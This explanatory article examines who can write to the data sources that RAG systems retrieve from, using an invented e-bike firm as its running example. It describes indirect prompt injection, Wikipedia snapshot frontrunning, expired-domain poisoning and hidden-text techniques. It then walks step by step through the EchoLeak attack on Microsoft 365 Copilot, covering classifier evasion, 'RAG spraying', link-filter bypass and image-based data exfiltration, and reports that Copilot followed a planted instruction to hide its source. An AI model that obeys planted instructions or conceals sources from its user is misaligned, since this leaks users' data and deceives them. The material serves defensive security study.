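# Who can write to a RAG database: the security of systems that retrieve from logs, customer records, webpages, emails and chat messages

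## How does text get into a RAG database, and what happens to it there?

Retrieval-augmented generation (RAG) is a technique for answering questions with a language model. Software searches a collection of texts, called the knowledge database, for passages related to a question and passes them to the model along with the question. Organisations use RAG to get answers from material that wasn't in the model's training data, such as product manuals, support tickets or last week's email. The software can also show users which documents an answer drew on.

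Lewis, Perez and colleagues (2020) introduced the technique under this name in *Retrieval-Augmented Generation for Knowledge-Intensive NLP Tasks*. They split a December 2018 copy of Wikipedia into 21 million passages of about 100 words each, and trained a model to answer questions using the five or ten passages that best matched each question. A language model on its own stores what it has learned in its parameters, the numbers set during training, so changing that knowledge usually takes more training. Lewis and colleagues could update their system by swapping the passages. This creates a security risk because anyone who can change the database can change the answers. Xu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) point out in *A Survey of Secure Retrieval-Augmented Generation* that such a person doesn't need to change the model or the prompt that the user sees.

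The 2020 experiment used a fixed copy of one website. Commercial RAG products copy text on a schedule from ticket systems, file stores, wikis and other sources, and people outside the organisation write some of that text. The security of these products therefore depends partly on who can write to each source.

### From the source to the index

Velmarsh Cycles is an invented company that sells electric bicycles online. Its support staff ask a RAG assistant questions, and one of the assistant's sources is a public repair forum. Suppose a rider posts there that charging the battery in a freezing shed for a few nights cut its range by a third.

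The post reaches the company through a connector, software that copies or reads content from a source. This one visits the forum every night, downloads new pages and strips them to plain text. The software then cuts the text into chunks, passages short enough to search and to give to a model. OpenAI's *Retrieval*, a guide to the company's hosted search service, gives a default chunk length of 800 tokens (a token is a word or part of one), with neighbouring chunks overlapping by 400. A new chunk begins every 400 tokens, so a sentence in the middle of a long page appears in two chunks. If the rider's claim and a mechanic's correction are far apart in the thread, they can end up in different chunks, and a later search may return one without the other.

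Next, an embedding model turns each chunk into an embedding, a list of numbers (a vector), so that texts with similar meanings have vectors that lie close together. The software writes these vectors to an index. According to Amazon Web Services' *How Amazon Bedrock knowledge bases work*, the index in its RAG service links each chunk to its original document. That link does not by itself identify who wrote the chunk, and a document such as a forum page or an email thread can have several authors.

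No one needs to look at the text during this process. OpenAI's service chunks, embeds and indexes a file automatically once someone adds it. Microsoft's *Connectors overview* says that once an administrator connects a source to Microsoft 365 Copilot, the assistant in Microsoft's office software, indexing also runs automatically and checks the source periodically for changes.

Edits and deletions go through the same process as new text and take effect after a delay. According to AWS's *Sync your data with your Amazon Bedrock knowledge base*, changes to the source files reach the index only when the operator runs a sync, which processes only added, modified or deleted documents. After an operator removes a file from an OpenAI index, search results may still include its content for a short period. If the forum's moderators take down a harmful post at noon, Velmarsh's assistant can still retrieve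 it that afternoon.

### How the system chooses what to retrieve

Some months later, a Velmarsh employee asks the assistant whether customers can leave a bicycle plugged in outdoors in January. To answer, the system has to pick a few chunks out of many thousands.

Shafran, Schuster and Shmatikov (2024), in *Machine Against the RAG*, set out the usual rule in symbols. Let D be the database, Q the query, E the embedding model and sim a function that measures how similar two vectors are. Every text d in D gets a score:

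score(d) = sim(E(Q), E(d))

The system then takes the k texts with the highest scores, a method called top-k retrieval. In practice, each text d is a chunk. Shafran and colleagues set k to 5 in most of their experiments, and OpenAI's service returns at most 10 results unless the developer asks for more. *A Survey on Knowledge-Oriented Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2025) lists two common choices for sim, the dot product and cosine similarity. The dot product multiplies the vectors entry by entry and adds up the products. Cosine similarity divides that sum by the lengths of both vectors, so only their directions affect the score.

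OpenAI illustrates the effect with the query "When did we go to the moon?" A sentence about the first lunar landing in July 1969 scores 0% on shared keywords and 65% on embedding similarity. A sentence about eating a moon cake has the highest keyword score, 40%, and the lowest embedding similarity, 28%. Similarly, an employee's question about January can retrieve the rider's post about a freezing shed even if the two share no words. Many systems also run a keyword search and merge the two rankings, which is called hybrid retrieval.

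Under this rule, a newly added text reaches the model whenever fewer than k others outscore it. The formula measures similarity to the question and has no term for the author or for accuracy. But Microsoft's ranking also uses freshness and the user's context, and OpenAI lets developers restrict a search to files with certain attributes, such as a range of dates. A developer could use such attributes to separate staff documents from strangers' posts if the connector recorded the difference when the text came in.

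### Why instructions and documents arrive together

Once the chunks are selected, the software assembles the context, which is all the text the model receives for one answer. The prompt that Shafran and colleagues used is simple and typical. It opens with a line introducing the context information, followed by the retrieved documents. The operator's instructions come next, telling the model to answer from that context and not from prior knowledge, and to reply "I don't know" if the context is insufficient. The user's query comes last. The model therefore receives the operator's instructions and the strangers' documents in a single string of text.

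The system of Lewis and colleagues worked differently at this point. It joined the question to one passage at a time, computed how probable each answer was given that passage, and added up the results. In one of its two versions the sum was

p(y | x) ≈ Σ p(z | x) · p(y | x, z)

where x is the question, y an answer, and z runs over the k retrieved passages. The factor p(z | x) gives more weight to passages that match the question better. Because the model never received two passages side by side, wording in one could not direct it to disregard another. A prompt that holds all k documents at once offers no such separation.

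Conventional software usually separates commands from content. Attackers used to be able to type commands in SQL, the standard language for querying databases, into a web form, and the database would run them. Programmers fixed this with parameterised queries, which pass the typed text to the database engine in a slot that the engine never interprets as a command. In December 2025 David C, a technical director at the United Kingdom's National Cyber Security Centre, argued in *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)* that language models may never get an equivalent fix, because a model predicts the next token from all the text so far, and nothing inherent in this operation distinguishes data from instructions.

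Developers can enclose retrieved text in markers and label it as data. David C accepts that this makes attacks harder, but it does not change the underlying operation. *A Lifecycle and Application-Stack Survey of Large Language Model Vulnerabilities* (2026) similarly concludes that markers and role labels are useful engineering practices but do not create a hard security boundary.

In indirect prompt injection, an attacker exploits the missing boundary by placing instructions in content that a model will later read, so that the model follows them as if they came from its user or operator. *Not what you've signed up for* (Greshake, Endres and colleagues, 2023) introduced the concept and demonstrated it on Bing Chat, then Microsoft's search assistant. Earlier work on prompt injection had assumed a hostile user typing into the chatbot, but an indirect attacker never needs to open it. David C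 gives the example of a job applicant who hides a sentence in a CV instructing the recruiter's screening system to approve the application. *Defending Against Prompt Injection with DataFilter* (2025) treats the application's own prompt as trusted and anything from an external source, including retrieved documents, as untrusted. The model receives both, and developers train it to give priority to the operator's instructions, which makes attacks less likely to succeed but does not rule them out.

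Indirect prompt injection is one kind of document-level attack, in which someone adds or edits documents in the database without touching the model, its settings or the user's query. A document can do damage without containing any instructions, for instance by stating a falsehood that the model repeats, or by causing the system to decline to answer (jamming). Shafran and colleagues use the term more broadly, treating every poisoning of a RAG database as a form of indirect prompt injection. The narrower sense, which covers only planted instructions, is more useful to a defender because a filter that looks for such instructions will let through a plain false statement about battery care.

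### Reading and writing are separate powers

Documentation for commercial products covers read permissions at length. Microsoft's indexing connectors, for example, copy each item along with its access control list, which records the permitted users, and Copilot shows an item only to people who can already open it in the source system. These permissions guard against leaks, but they don't establish who wrote an item or whether it is true.

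For document-level attacks, a person has write access to a database if they can cause text of their choosing to enter it, whether or not they have an account on the system that holds it. A stranger who emails the support address has write access because the email is stored where the assistant will search, even though the stranger will probably never see any of the assistant's answers. A temporary worker in the Velmarsh call centre, by contrast, may query customer records all day without permission to edit them.

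An attacker who can both write to the database and query the system has an advantage over one who can only write to it. Shafran and colleagues assumed an attacker who can insert and repeatedly edit a single document, cannot see the others, and can query the system and observe its answers. This attacker can revise the document until the answer changes. Greshake and colleagues described attackers with no direct access to the target system, who have to write their text in advance and hope that the system retrieves it. These attackers must guess what else the database contains, or build a copy of the system and practise on that.

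Greshake and colleagues also distinguished passive from active methods of delivering planted text. In passive methods, the attacker leaves the text in a public place, such as a website or a social media post, and relies on retrieval to pick it up. In active methods, the attacker sends it to the target, for example by email. For Velmarsh, the forum post is passive delivery, while planted text emailed to the support mailbox would be active delivery, because the sender has chosen Velmarsh as the target.

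### Internal, external and curated databases

Shafran and colleagues classify databases by where their text comes from. An internal database draws on the organisation's own systems, such as logs, customer records, mail and chat. An external database draws on sources outside the organisation, such as webpages, reviews and social media. The classification depends on which system held the text, not on who wrote it. For example, they count customer feedback as internal, although customers write it.

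Vendors sometimes use the words differently. In Microsoft's documentation, "external" data is anything held outside Microsoft 365, so a firm's own customer records count as external if they are stored in Salesforce, a widely used sales database. Microsoft's search ranks external items on equal terms with documents from inside Microsoft 365.

A database is curated if a responsible person has inspected and approved every document in it. Velmarsh could curate an internal collection, such as its own repair manuals, or an external one, such as thirty manufacturers' pages that an engineer has checked. The 21 million Wikipedia passages in the 2020 experiment would not qualify, because volunteers write Wikipedia and Lewis and colleagues used all of it. A curated database can also stop being curated if the connector keeps copying new versions of an approved page, because the database will eventually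 contain text that the engineer never saw.

### Index and live reading

An assistant can also query a mailbox, ticket system or log at the moment of the request, without indexing it first. Microsoft's synced connectors index content on a recurring schedule, while its federated connectors query the source at runtime. Bhatia (2026), in *Federated Copilot connectors*, announced the general availability of federated connectors in May 2026, to administrators first, and described a sales manager using them to check customer records and recently updated support tickets. ChatGPT can also search connected services on request, and for some of them OpenAI lets administrators index selected content in advance. OpenAI's *Intercom*, a help page about connecting ChatGPT to a customer-service platform, lists customer conversations, tickets and help-centre articles among the material ChatGPT can use.

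Text can be written by the same route whether the system copies a source into an index or searches it live. For example, a nightly copying job and a live search can both retrieve an email from the support mailbox. In an index, a chunk has to outscore passages from every source the operator has loaded, which may cover years of material. A live search covers a single source, and often only one user's share of it. The source's own search function may choose the candidates, perhaps by keyword or date, so a recent message on the right subject could compete with very few others.

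Text can sometimes reach a model without competing with other text for retrieval. In 2023 Greshake and colleagues examined a Bing Chat sidebar in Microsoft's Edge browser that could read whatever page the user had open. They found that instructions on the page affected the model even when the user could not see them. The page did not have to rank highly in a search, because the user had already opened it. Much the same is true of emails when an assistant summarises the newest one.

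A live search can find new text as soon as it reaches the source, and can no longer find it once it is deleted there. An index reflects additions and deletions only after a delay, so it can still return deleted text. Microsoft describes its federated connectors as read-only, which means that the connector cannot alter the source, but customers and correspondents can still write to it.

### The five feeds of Velmarsh Cycles

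Velmarsh's assistant retrieves text from five feeds. Connectors copy webpages, staff chat and customer records into an index every night, and the assistant searches the support mailbox and the web server's logs live. The entries below are assumptions about an ordinary firm like Velmarsh, and a real company would have to work out its own.

| Feed | Who can add text | Is an account needed? | Does anyone review the text first? |
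|---|---|---|---|
| Webpages: a repair forum, a review site, manufacturers' pages | Forum members, reviewers, and whoever runs each site | A free one, for the forum and the review site | Nobody at Velmarsh; forum moderators act after a post appears |
| Email: the support mailbox | Anyone who has the address | No | No; a spam filter stops some messages |
| Chat: staff channels, one of them shared with a courier firm | Employees and invited courier staff | Yes, a staff or guest account | No |
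| Customer records | Support staff, and customers through a contact form that copies their words into the record | Staff need one, customers do not | No; staff read the words when they open the case, often after the nightly copy |
| Logs: the web server's record of requests | The server writes each entry and copies in parts of what the visitor's browser sent | No | No |

By the definitions above, the webpages make up an external database and the other four feeds are internal. None of the five is curated. Chat is the only feed that requires an account granted by Velmarsh, so the other three internal feeds accept text from people the company has never approved. The logs are the least obvious of these, because the company's own server writes every entry. But the server records the address each visitor requests, even if the page does not exist, so visitors can put text of their choice in the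 logs by including it in the address.

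## Which webpages and other public sources can an adversary write to?

Velmarsh Cycles copies a repair forum, a review site and several manufacturers' pages into its index every night. Outsiders can write to public sources like these at little or no cost. The sources differ in what an outsider needs in order to write to them and in how likely somebody is to remove the text.

| Source | What a writer needs | Who can remove the text |
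|---|---|---|
| Wikipedia and other open wikis | Usually nothing | Any other editor |
| Forums, review sites, social media, public code repositories | A free account | Moderators or the platform; in a code repository, also its owner |
| A website of one's own | A domain name and hosting | The site's owner, or occasionally the hosting company |
| An expired domain that other people still rely on | The registration fee | The new owner, or occasionally the hosting company |

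### Wikipedia and the 6.5% estimate

An attacker can edit nearly any Wikipedia article. Work on RAG security often repeats that an attacker could maliciously edit 6.5% of Wikipedia's documents, but that number is an estimate of how often a single bad edit, made at a well-chosen moment, would end up in one of the copies of Wikipedia that developers download. It comes from *Poisoning Web-Scale Training Datasets is Practical* (Carlini, Jagielski and colleagues, 2023), which studied the data that developers use to train models.

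Wikipedia forbids crawlers from scraping the live site and offers copies of it, called snapshots, instead. It makes a snapshot of the English edition on the 1st and 20th of each month. Several processes run in parallel, each copying a share of the articles in order of ID number, which takes nearly a day. If a vandal edits an article just before a process reaches it, the edit stays in the snapshot even if a volunteer reverts it on the live site minutes later. Carlini and colleagues called this frontrunning.

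The vandal has to know when the process will reach the article. Wikimedia publishes the start time of each snapshot, and the processes run at nearly the same pace every time, so the time for article i is roughly

t(i) ≈ t₀ + (t(i, previous) − t₀(previous))

where t₀ is the start of the current snapshot and the bracket is how long the previous snapshot took to get to the same article. Wikipedia doesn't publish that duration. Carlini and colleagues worked it out by checking which edits had made it into the previous snapshot and which had come too late. Allowing for errors in both steps, they concluded that an attacker could place an edit within about an hour of the right moment.

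They then measured how quickly volunteers undo bad edits. They searched every edit to English Wikipedia from January 2021 to June 2022 for reversions, which they identified by words such as "revert" in the editors' comments, and measured the time between each reversion and the preceding edit. About half of the reversions came within five minutes and 90% within a day, but roughly 32% took more than an hour.

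An attacker who edits too early gives volunteers time to revert, and one who edits too late misses the snapshot. Carlini and colleagues combined the two risks in a sum over the set D of all articles:

A(a) = (1/|D|) · Σ (1 − p(i)) · (1 − late(i))

Here a is an adjustment to the predicted time, p(i) is the probability that someone reverts the edit before the snapshot, and late(i) is 1 if the edit misses the snapshot and 0 otherwise. The best choice of a gave 0.065, which is the 6.5% figure.

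Carlini and colleagues did not edit any articles, and they thought an attacker would probably fall short of 6.5% in practice because Wikipedia limits the rate of edits and bans abusive IP addresses. They also chose the value of a with hindsight. On the other hand, they assumed the worst case for the attacker about the uncertain snapshot times, and they allowed one attempt per article, although an attacker could try again. Their data also include only edits that somebody reverted, and a plausible false number that no volunteer notices would last longer than any of these.

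The same calculation for 35 other language editions gave results from 0.95% to 25.3%, with a median of 8.2%. Of those editions, 22 were easier to poison than the English one, mostly because their snapshots ran on a more predictable schedule.

### What carries over to a RAG index

The estimate applies fairly directly to an operator who loads a Wikipedia snapshot into a RAG system, as Lewis and colleagues did with the December 2018 copy. A bad edit in the operator's snapshot stays in the index until the operator loads a newer snapshot.

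An attacker usually can't look up when a connector will next re-crawl a page. Carlini and colleagues considered a similar case when they discussed defences. If Wikipedia copied its articles in random order over 24 hours, and volunteers took 2.5 hours on average to catch vandalism, then 1 − 2.5/24, or about 90%, of articles would escape a bad edit made at a random time. By the same arithmetic, a daily crawl at an unknown hour would pick up about one bad edit in ten. This is no lower than the original estimate of 6.5%, partly because the simpler calculation leaves out that estimate's cautious assumptions. But the damage doesn't last as long, because the next crawl after the reversion replaces the bad text.

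The 6.5% figure is relevant to attacks on training data, which need to corrupt some fraction of it. In earlier work, some of these attacks had succeeded with as little as 0.001%. But someone who wants to change a RAG system's answer to one question about lithium batteries needs only an article that the question will retrieve. Their chance of success depends on how closely volunteers watch that article, and Carlini and colleagues noted that attackers might pick less active ones.

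### Forums, reviews and other accounts

Wikipedia keeps a public history of every edit, so researchers can measure how quickly edits are reverted. Most forums, review sites and social networks publish no comparable record, so there is much less evidence on how long a planted post survives. A post generally stays up until a moderator notices it or another user reports it. In a code repository, the owner has to accept any change to the code, but anyone with an account can usually open an issue or start a repository of their own.

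In *Indirect Prompt Injection in the Wild*, Khodayari, Acharya and Zhang (2026) give some of the few survival figures from outside Wikipedia. They searched 1.2 billion URLs from the October 2025 edition of Common Crawl, a public archive of webpages, for instructions aimed at AI systems. They confirmed 12,075 such instructions on 9,676 pages. Site operators had placed 80.6% of these themselves. Another 17.6% were in material that other parties supply to a platform, such as job postings, and 1.8% (220 instructions on 81 sites) were in comments and other user posts.

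Khodayari and colleagues then checked older copies of the same pages in the Internet Archive. Among the copies they could retrieve, planted instructions already appeared in 93% of those from three months earlier, 77% from six months earlier and 66% from a year earlier. Many surviving instructions are therefore old, but these figures don't show what share of all planted instructions survive, because the sample excludes any removed before October 2025. The team found more turnover when it reloaded pages in January 2026. By then, 1,583 of the 4,608 instructions written into the visible structure of a page were gone. Some of those pages were job listings that had closed. Neither set of figures separates user posts from text written by site owners, who have no reason to delete their own instructions.

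### Sites of one's own and expired domains

An attacker decides what to publish on their own website and how long it stays there. Velmarsh would not retrieve such a site, because its connector visits a fixed list of addresses, but an assistant that searches the whole web might.

An attacker can replace content on a fixed list of web addresses by registering a listed domain that has expired. Owners rent domain names for a period, and when they stop paying, anyone can register the name and publish new content at the old addresses. In the same 2023 work, Carlini and colleagues examined ten image datasets that consist of captions and web addresses, so each user must download the images separately. They called the attack split-view poisoning because later users may receive different images from the ones the list's compilers saw.

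"Poisoning Web-Scale Training Datasets is Practical" estimates that an attacker could spend $60 a year on expired domains and control 0.01% of the images in either LAION-400M or COYO-700M, two datasets with hundreds of millions of entries. COYO-700M was vulnerable on the day it was released, 30 August 2022, because compiling it had taken nearly a year and some domains had expired by then. Older datasets generally had a larger share of their images on expired domains. The share was 6.48% for PubFig, a set of celebrity faces from 2010, and 0.29% for LAION-2B-en, from 2022.

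To find out whether anyone still downloaded from these addresses, Carlini and colleagues bought six expired domains per dataset, served no images from them, and logged the requests. In six months they counted more than 800 downloads that an attacker could have poisoned. They also looked for signs that someone had already used the method and found none. The one suspicious domain in a smaller dataset belonged to a speculator who returned an advertisement for every image.

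These numbers describe image collections, and the share of lapsed domains on a typical RAG operator's list could be quite different. The same attack applies to any list of approved addresses, though, and a connector that re-crawls every night will fetch whatever the new owner of a lapsed domain publishes. Carlini and colleagues recommended storing a cryptographic hash of each file, a short code that changes if the file changes at all, and rejecting files that no longer match. That suits a fixed dataset better than a RAG index, whose operator re-crawls to pick up changes. Even for images, the check would reject many harmless files. Of 2.9 million images from a 2018 dataset that were still online in 2023, only 1.1 million matched their original hashes, and most of the mismatches had innocent causes such as resizing.

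### Text that people can't see

A webpage is text mixed with markup, and browsers use styling rules to display it. A parser that strips the markup usually ignores those rules, so text that readers can't see, such as white letters on a white background, letters one pixel high or a paragraph placed far off the edge of the screen, can come out as ordinary sentences. Pages also come with text that browsers never display, such as programmers' comments, descriptions for search engines, and the header fields that a server sends ahead of the page. Any of this text can enter an index if the connector keeps it.

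A server can also send different pages to different visitors, which is called cloaking. For instance, it can check whether a request comes from a browser or a known crawler. An engineer who opens the page to approve it would see a harmless version. Common Crawl might receive that version too, so Khodayari and colleagues could not have counted instructions that sites served only to particular AI systems.

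Adding pages found through Censys and Shodan, two services that scan internet-connected machines, to the Common Crawl results brought the total to 15,387 instructions on 11,722 pages. About 70% of the instructions were in places that browsers don't display, and more than half were in header fields. Of the 4,608 in the part of a page that browsers render, only 236 were visible to readers. The most common way to hide them was low contrast between text and background, with 2,397 cases. The test counted text with any contrast ratio below 4.5 as hidden, though many people can read text somewhat below that level.

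Khodayari and colleagues also tested whether models follow such planted instructions. They asked 13 models to summarise the page containing each of 100 distinct instructions, in four formats, for a total of 5,200 runs. When the page had been stripped to plain text, models followed the instruction in 3.9% of runs, and the smallest models did so in 8%. The rate was 1.1% for full HTML and for a structured snapshot of the rendered page, and 0.2% for the server's raw response. Markup shows that a sentence was hidden, and stripping removes that clue. However, some of the gap comes from failed runs, because the HTML and raw versions were often too long for a model to process.

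Velmarsh's connector stores plain text. If Velmarsh's engineer approves a page by reading it in a browser, the index may contain sentences the engineer never saw, and the database isn't curated in the sense defined earlier.

### Planted instructions on the live web

Khodayari and colleagues found prompt injections at about one in every 124,000 Common Crawl addresses they searched. They looked for 3,963 known phrases and then checked the matches, about half of which were harmless, such as tutorials on prompt injection. The method misses unfamiliar wording and most other languages, so the true number is higher.

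Of the 15,387 instructions in the combined set, 8,894 tried to disrupt AI systems, typically by making them output nonsense. Another 4,093 tried to stop AI systems from reusing personal or copyrighted material, and 3,096 tried to make bots reveal themselves. These counts overlap because an instruction could have several aims. Most of the instructions had little to do with deceiving a company's customers. A RAG operator has more reason to worry about the 1,521, on 139 sites, that promoted a product or source or demanded a favourable review. Only 13 tried to extract secrets.

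Google (2026) reported similar findings on 23 April from its own scans of Common Crawl, whose monthly editions hold two to three billion pages. It found pranks, attempts to promote businesses, and a small number of attempts to steal data or delete files, most of them crude. The malicious category grew by 32% between November 2025 and February 2026. Google gave no absolute counts, so the increase could be from dozens of pages or thousands. Common Crawl leaves out most social media because its crawler skips sites that require a login.

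Unit 42, the research group of the security company Palo Alto Networks, described live pages found by its monitoring, including what it called its first observed case of planted text meant to get an advertisement past an AI reviewer. VPN Central's *Indirect prompt injection attacks are no longer theoretical* dates that work to 3 March 2026 and counts 22 techniques in it, though this number doesn't show how many pages use them. According to Help Net Security's *Indirect prompt injection is taking hold in the wild*, neither Google nor the security company Forcepoint found sophisticated coordinated campaigns, but Forcepoint saw the same templates on several domains and took this as a sign of organised tooling.

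Some legitimate businesses plant text to influence AI recommendations. In February, Microsoft (2026) reported more than 50 distinct prompts from 31 companies in 14 industries, hidden behind "Summarize with AI" buttons. Clicking a button opens an assistant with a request to remember the company as a trusted source. These prompts target the assistant's memory and arrive through the click, so they don't depend on retrieval.

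### Planted claims and AI search

All these surveys searched for phrases that give instructions, so they can't count a page that simply states a falsehood.

In February 2026, BBC technology journalist Thomas Germain spent 20 minutes writing an article for his personal website that ranked technology reporters by their skill at eating hot dogs. He put himself first and cited a championship that doesn't exist. In the BBC's *I hacked ChatGPT and Google's AI* (2026), he reported that in less than 24 hours ChatGPT, Google's Gemini app and the AI answers at the top of Google Search were repeating his claim. Anthropic's Claude did not repeat it, according to Newser's *I Fooled AI Into Thinking I'm a Hot Dog Eating Champ* (2026). Germain told Scientific American in *The BBC tech journalist who achieved hot dog eating glory* that his site gets little traffic.

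This was only one page, on an easy subject. Gizmodo's *You Can ‘Hack’ ChatGPT to Become the World’s Best Anything* pointed out that Google's data showed essentially no searches for it. Few if any other pages could have competed with Germain's, so it was likely to be among the top results under any ranking method. A page making a false claim about a popular bicycle would have to outrank many existing reviews.

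The effect may also have been brief for at least one product. On 25 February, an anonymous commenter on Schneier's *Poisoning AI Training Data* (2026), a security blog post, quoted an answer from xAI's chatbot Grok that called the article deliberately fake. By then, search could also find press coverage of the hoax. Despite the post's title, Germain almost certainly didn't affect any training data. A day is too short for companies to retrain their models, but long enough for a search engine to index a new page.

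### Misinformation that nobody planted

Retrieval also returns false and slanted text whose writers weren't thinking about AI systems. A rider who wrongly blames the cold for a worn-out battery can mislead Velmarsh's assistant as much as a competitor who lies about it.

Zeng, Gupta and colleagues (2025), in *Worse than Zero-shot?*, measured this effect with a benchmark called RAGuard. They collected 2,648 claims by United States presidential candidates from 2000 to 2024 that the fact-checker PolitiFact had judged true or false. For each claim they searched Reddit and kept the top results, 16,331 documents in all. They gave GPT-4 one document at a time and asked it to judge the claim. A document counted as supporting if GPT-4 got the right answer, misleading if it got the wrong one, and unrelated if GPT-4 considered it irrelevant. Of the documents, 16.4% were supporting, 11.1% misleading and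 72.5% unrelated.

All eight models tested judged claims more accurately without retrieval. Claude 3.5 Sonnet judged 74.5% of claims correctly without retrieval, 70.1% with the single best-matching document and 68.6% with five. The accuracy of OpenAI's o4-mini fell by less than one percentage point with retrieval. Every model's prompt included a warning that the retrieved text might be irrelevant or wrong. The share of claims that came with at least one misleading document rose from 21.3% when one document was retrieved to 44.8% when five were.

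When Zeng and colleagues supplied only misleading documents, accuracy fell to between 27% and 46%, worse than guessing, partly because they had selected documents that had misled GPT-4. The ordinary retrieval test is closer to what an operator would experience, but most of the Reddit posts were irrelevant to the claims, which may explain some of the lost accuracy. Reddit is also an unusually poor source of evidence about politics, so a collection of product manuals would probably reduce accuracy less.

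Zeng and colleagues also gave 64 of the claims to four people. The two with little political knowledge became more accurate when they could read the documents, while the two experts' accuracy stayed about the same. Four people are too few to show how readers in general would do, but their results suggest that the posts contained useful information that the models failed to separate from the rest.

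## How can an outsider put text into a company's emails and chat messages?

Anyone who knows a mailbox's address can put text into that mailbox by sending a message. Velmarsh Cycles lists its support address on every page of its shop. Its assistant searches that mailbox live, so it can find a stranger's message minutes after it arrives.

Outsiders can often write to calendars, shared files and chat channels as well. The table shows common arrangements, most of which an administrator can restrict.

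| Route | What the sender needs | What the company's staff must do before an assistant can find the text |
|---|---|---|
| Email | The address, and a message that passes the spam filter | Nothing |
| Calendar invitation | The address | Often nothing, because many calendars list an invitation before anyone accepts it |
| Shared file | The address, and an account with a file-sharing service | Nothing, if the assistant searches files that others have shared with the user; otherwise somebody has to save a copy |
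| Guest account in a chat workspace | An invitation from the company | Approve the guest once |
| Public chat channel | An account in the workspace | Nothing; the person who asks the assistant need not have joined the channel |

"Public" in the last row means open to every member of the workspace, not to the whole internet. An attacker who takes over a guest account, such as one belonging to Velmarsh's couriers, can write wherever that guest can.

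In most products, the assistant doesn't read the outsider's text until somebody asks a question that retrieves it. Other assistants run without a question. IEEE Spectrum points out that an assistant with access to an inbox can act on an email as soon as it arrives, before the recipient knows the message exists.

A recipient who opens the email may still miss the text. Many emails contain two versions of the message, one formatted and one plain. IEEE Spectrum describes emails in which the mail program displays the formatted version while the plain version contains instructions that an AI system can read. Senders can also hide text with the styling tricks that work on webpages.

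### EchoLeak

EchoLeak was a flaw in Microsoft 365 Copilot that allowed an outsider to steal company data by sending an employee a single email. Aim Labs, the research group of Aim Security, found it in January 2025. *Breaking down ‘EchoLeak’, the First Zero-Click AI Vulnerability Enabling Data Exfiltration* (Ravia, 2025) is the group's own account. Reddy and Gujral (2025) later reconstructed the stages and the timeline from public material in *EchoLeak*, without reproducing the attack.

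Copilot answered questions by searching the employee's mailbox, files, internal websites and Teams chats. The attacker could add text to the mailbox by sending an email, but only employees could query Copilot, so the attacker couldn't see its answers. To steal data, the attacker needed Copilot to retrieve the email, follow its instructions and send the data out of the company.

The email was plain text with no malware, so an ordinary spam filter was unlikely to stop it. Microsoft also ran a classifier meant to detect instructions aimed at Copilot and keep them from the model. Aim Labs got past it by addressing the instructions to the human recipient and never mentioning AI. Blocking every email that contains a request would block much of a company's mail. Ravia adds that developers have few good examples of real attacks to train such classifiers on. The boundary between outsiders' email and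 the text the model reads was the first to fail.

The attacker couldn't know what the employee would ask, and a short email would match only questions on its own subject. Aim Labs therefore wrote a long email that would be split into many chunks. Each chunk contained the same instructions under a different heading, on a subject that employees often ask about, such as leave or onboarding. Ravia calls this RAG spraying and reports that Copilot retrieved the email for questions on various topics, but gives no retrieval rate.

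Aim Labs had also considered swapping and adding characters. A language model can usually still read the altered text, but the text's embedding changes. With one of OpenAI's embedding models, the similarity between a text and its altered copy fell as low as 0.7, below the score for a phrase about greeting cards and one about the philosophy of science. Aim Labs did not use this method because it didn't know which embedding model Copilot used.

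Copilot placed the retrieved chunks of the email in its context along with the employee's documents. The read permissions worked as intended, since the employee was allowed to open both the email and the documents, but such permissions do not record who wrote a text. The email contained an instruction for the model to pick out the most sensitive information in the context. Ravia calls this an LLM scope violation, meaning that instructions from an untrusted source cause a model to use trusted data without the user's consent.

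The attacker could get only what was in Copilot's context at that moment, including the conversation so far, whatever Copilot had fetched for the question, and details loaded in advance, such as the names of the user and the organisation. The attacker could have learned much more of value from a question about a planned takeover than from one about the holiday calendar.

**An attacker can extract data through a link in the model's answer.** A web address can include extra text after the name of the page, and the server that receives a request normally logs the whole address. If a model writes a confidential figure into an address on the attacker's server, anyone who follows the link sends the attacker the figure. Microsoft had tried to prevent this by removing external links from Copilot's answers, but its filter recognised only the usual way of writing a link in Markdown, the markup that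 chat programs use for formatting. Aim Labs got past the filter by writing the link another way.

At this point, the employee still had to click the link, so Aim Labs replaced it with an image, which browsers load automatically. Copilot's content security policy, a list of the sites from which the browser may load material, blocked the image at first because the attacker's server wasn't on the list. The list did include several Microsoft services, and one belonging to Teams would fetch any address passed to it. The browser sent the request to Teams, which forwarded it, along with the stolen data, to the attacker. An earlier version used SharePoint, Microsoft's service for internal websites, but required the employee to accept an invitation to the attacker's site.

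Copilot normally cites the documents it used for an answer. The email contained an instruction not to mention the email, and Copilot followed it, so the employee would have seen at most a broken image.

People call EchoLeak a zero-click attack because the employee didn't have to open the email or click anything in the answer. The attack still required the employee to ask Copilot something that made it retrieve the email.

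### Severity, fix and exploitation

Microsoft fixed the flaw on its own servers in May 2025, about four months after Aim Labs reported it, and published an advisory on 11 June. In the official entry, reproduced in GCVE's *CVE-2025-32711* (2025), Microsoft scored the flaw's severity at 9.3 out of 10 (critical), and the United States' National Vulnerability Database scored it at 7.5 (high). Both rated the flaw as exploitable without privileges or any action by the user. Microsoft's score is higher because it also includes harm beyond the flawed component and a small loss of data integrity.

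exploitDog's *CVE-2025-32711* (2025), a copy of Microsoft's advisory, lists the flaw as not exploited and fully mitigated, with nothing for customers to do. On 14 June CISA, the American cybersecurity agency, likewise recorded no exploitation, though it judged that attackers could automate the attack and that its technical impact was total. Copilot runs only on Microsoft's servers, so outsiders have no independent way to check whether anyone used the flaw before May. Ravia says that, as far as Aim Labs knows, no setting available to a customer's administrator would have prevented it. Aim sells software to block such attacks, so it benefits commercially from that conclusion, but the fix was indeed on Microsoft's side.

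More information-disclosure flaws in Copilot were reported after the fix. STAR Labs' *CVE-2025-59252* (2025) describes a command injection from October 2025 that let an unauthorised attacker obtain information over a network. The flaw also scored 9.3, and Microsoft again reported no exploitation. Microsoft published another advisory, *CVE-2026-26129 M365 Copilot Information Disclosure Vulnerability*, in 2026.

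### Other leaks through answers and actions

Ravia presents EchoLeak as the first zero-click flaw of its kind in a major AI product. The software developer Simon Willison had already seen data leak through links in answers from a dozen products, and his blog post *Breaking down ‘EchoLeak’, the First Zero-Click AI Vulnerability Enabling Data Exfiltration* calls EchoLeak an extended variant of this kind of leak. He lists three conditions that make it possible: the system has access to private data, reads text from an attacker, and can send data out. An assistant connected to a company mailbox meets the first two as soon as someone turns it on.

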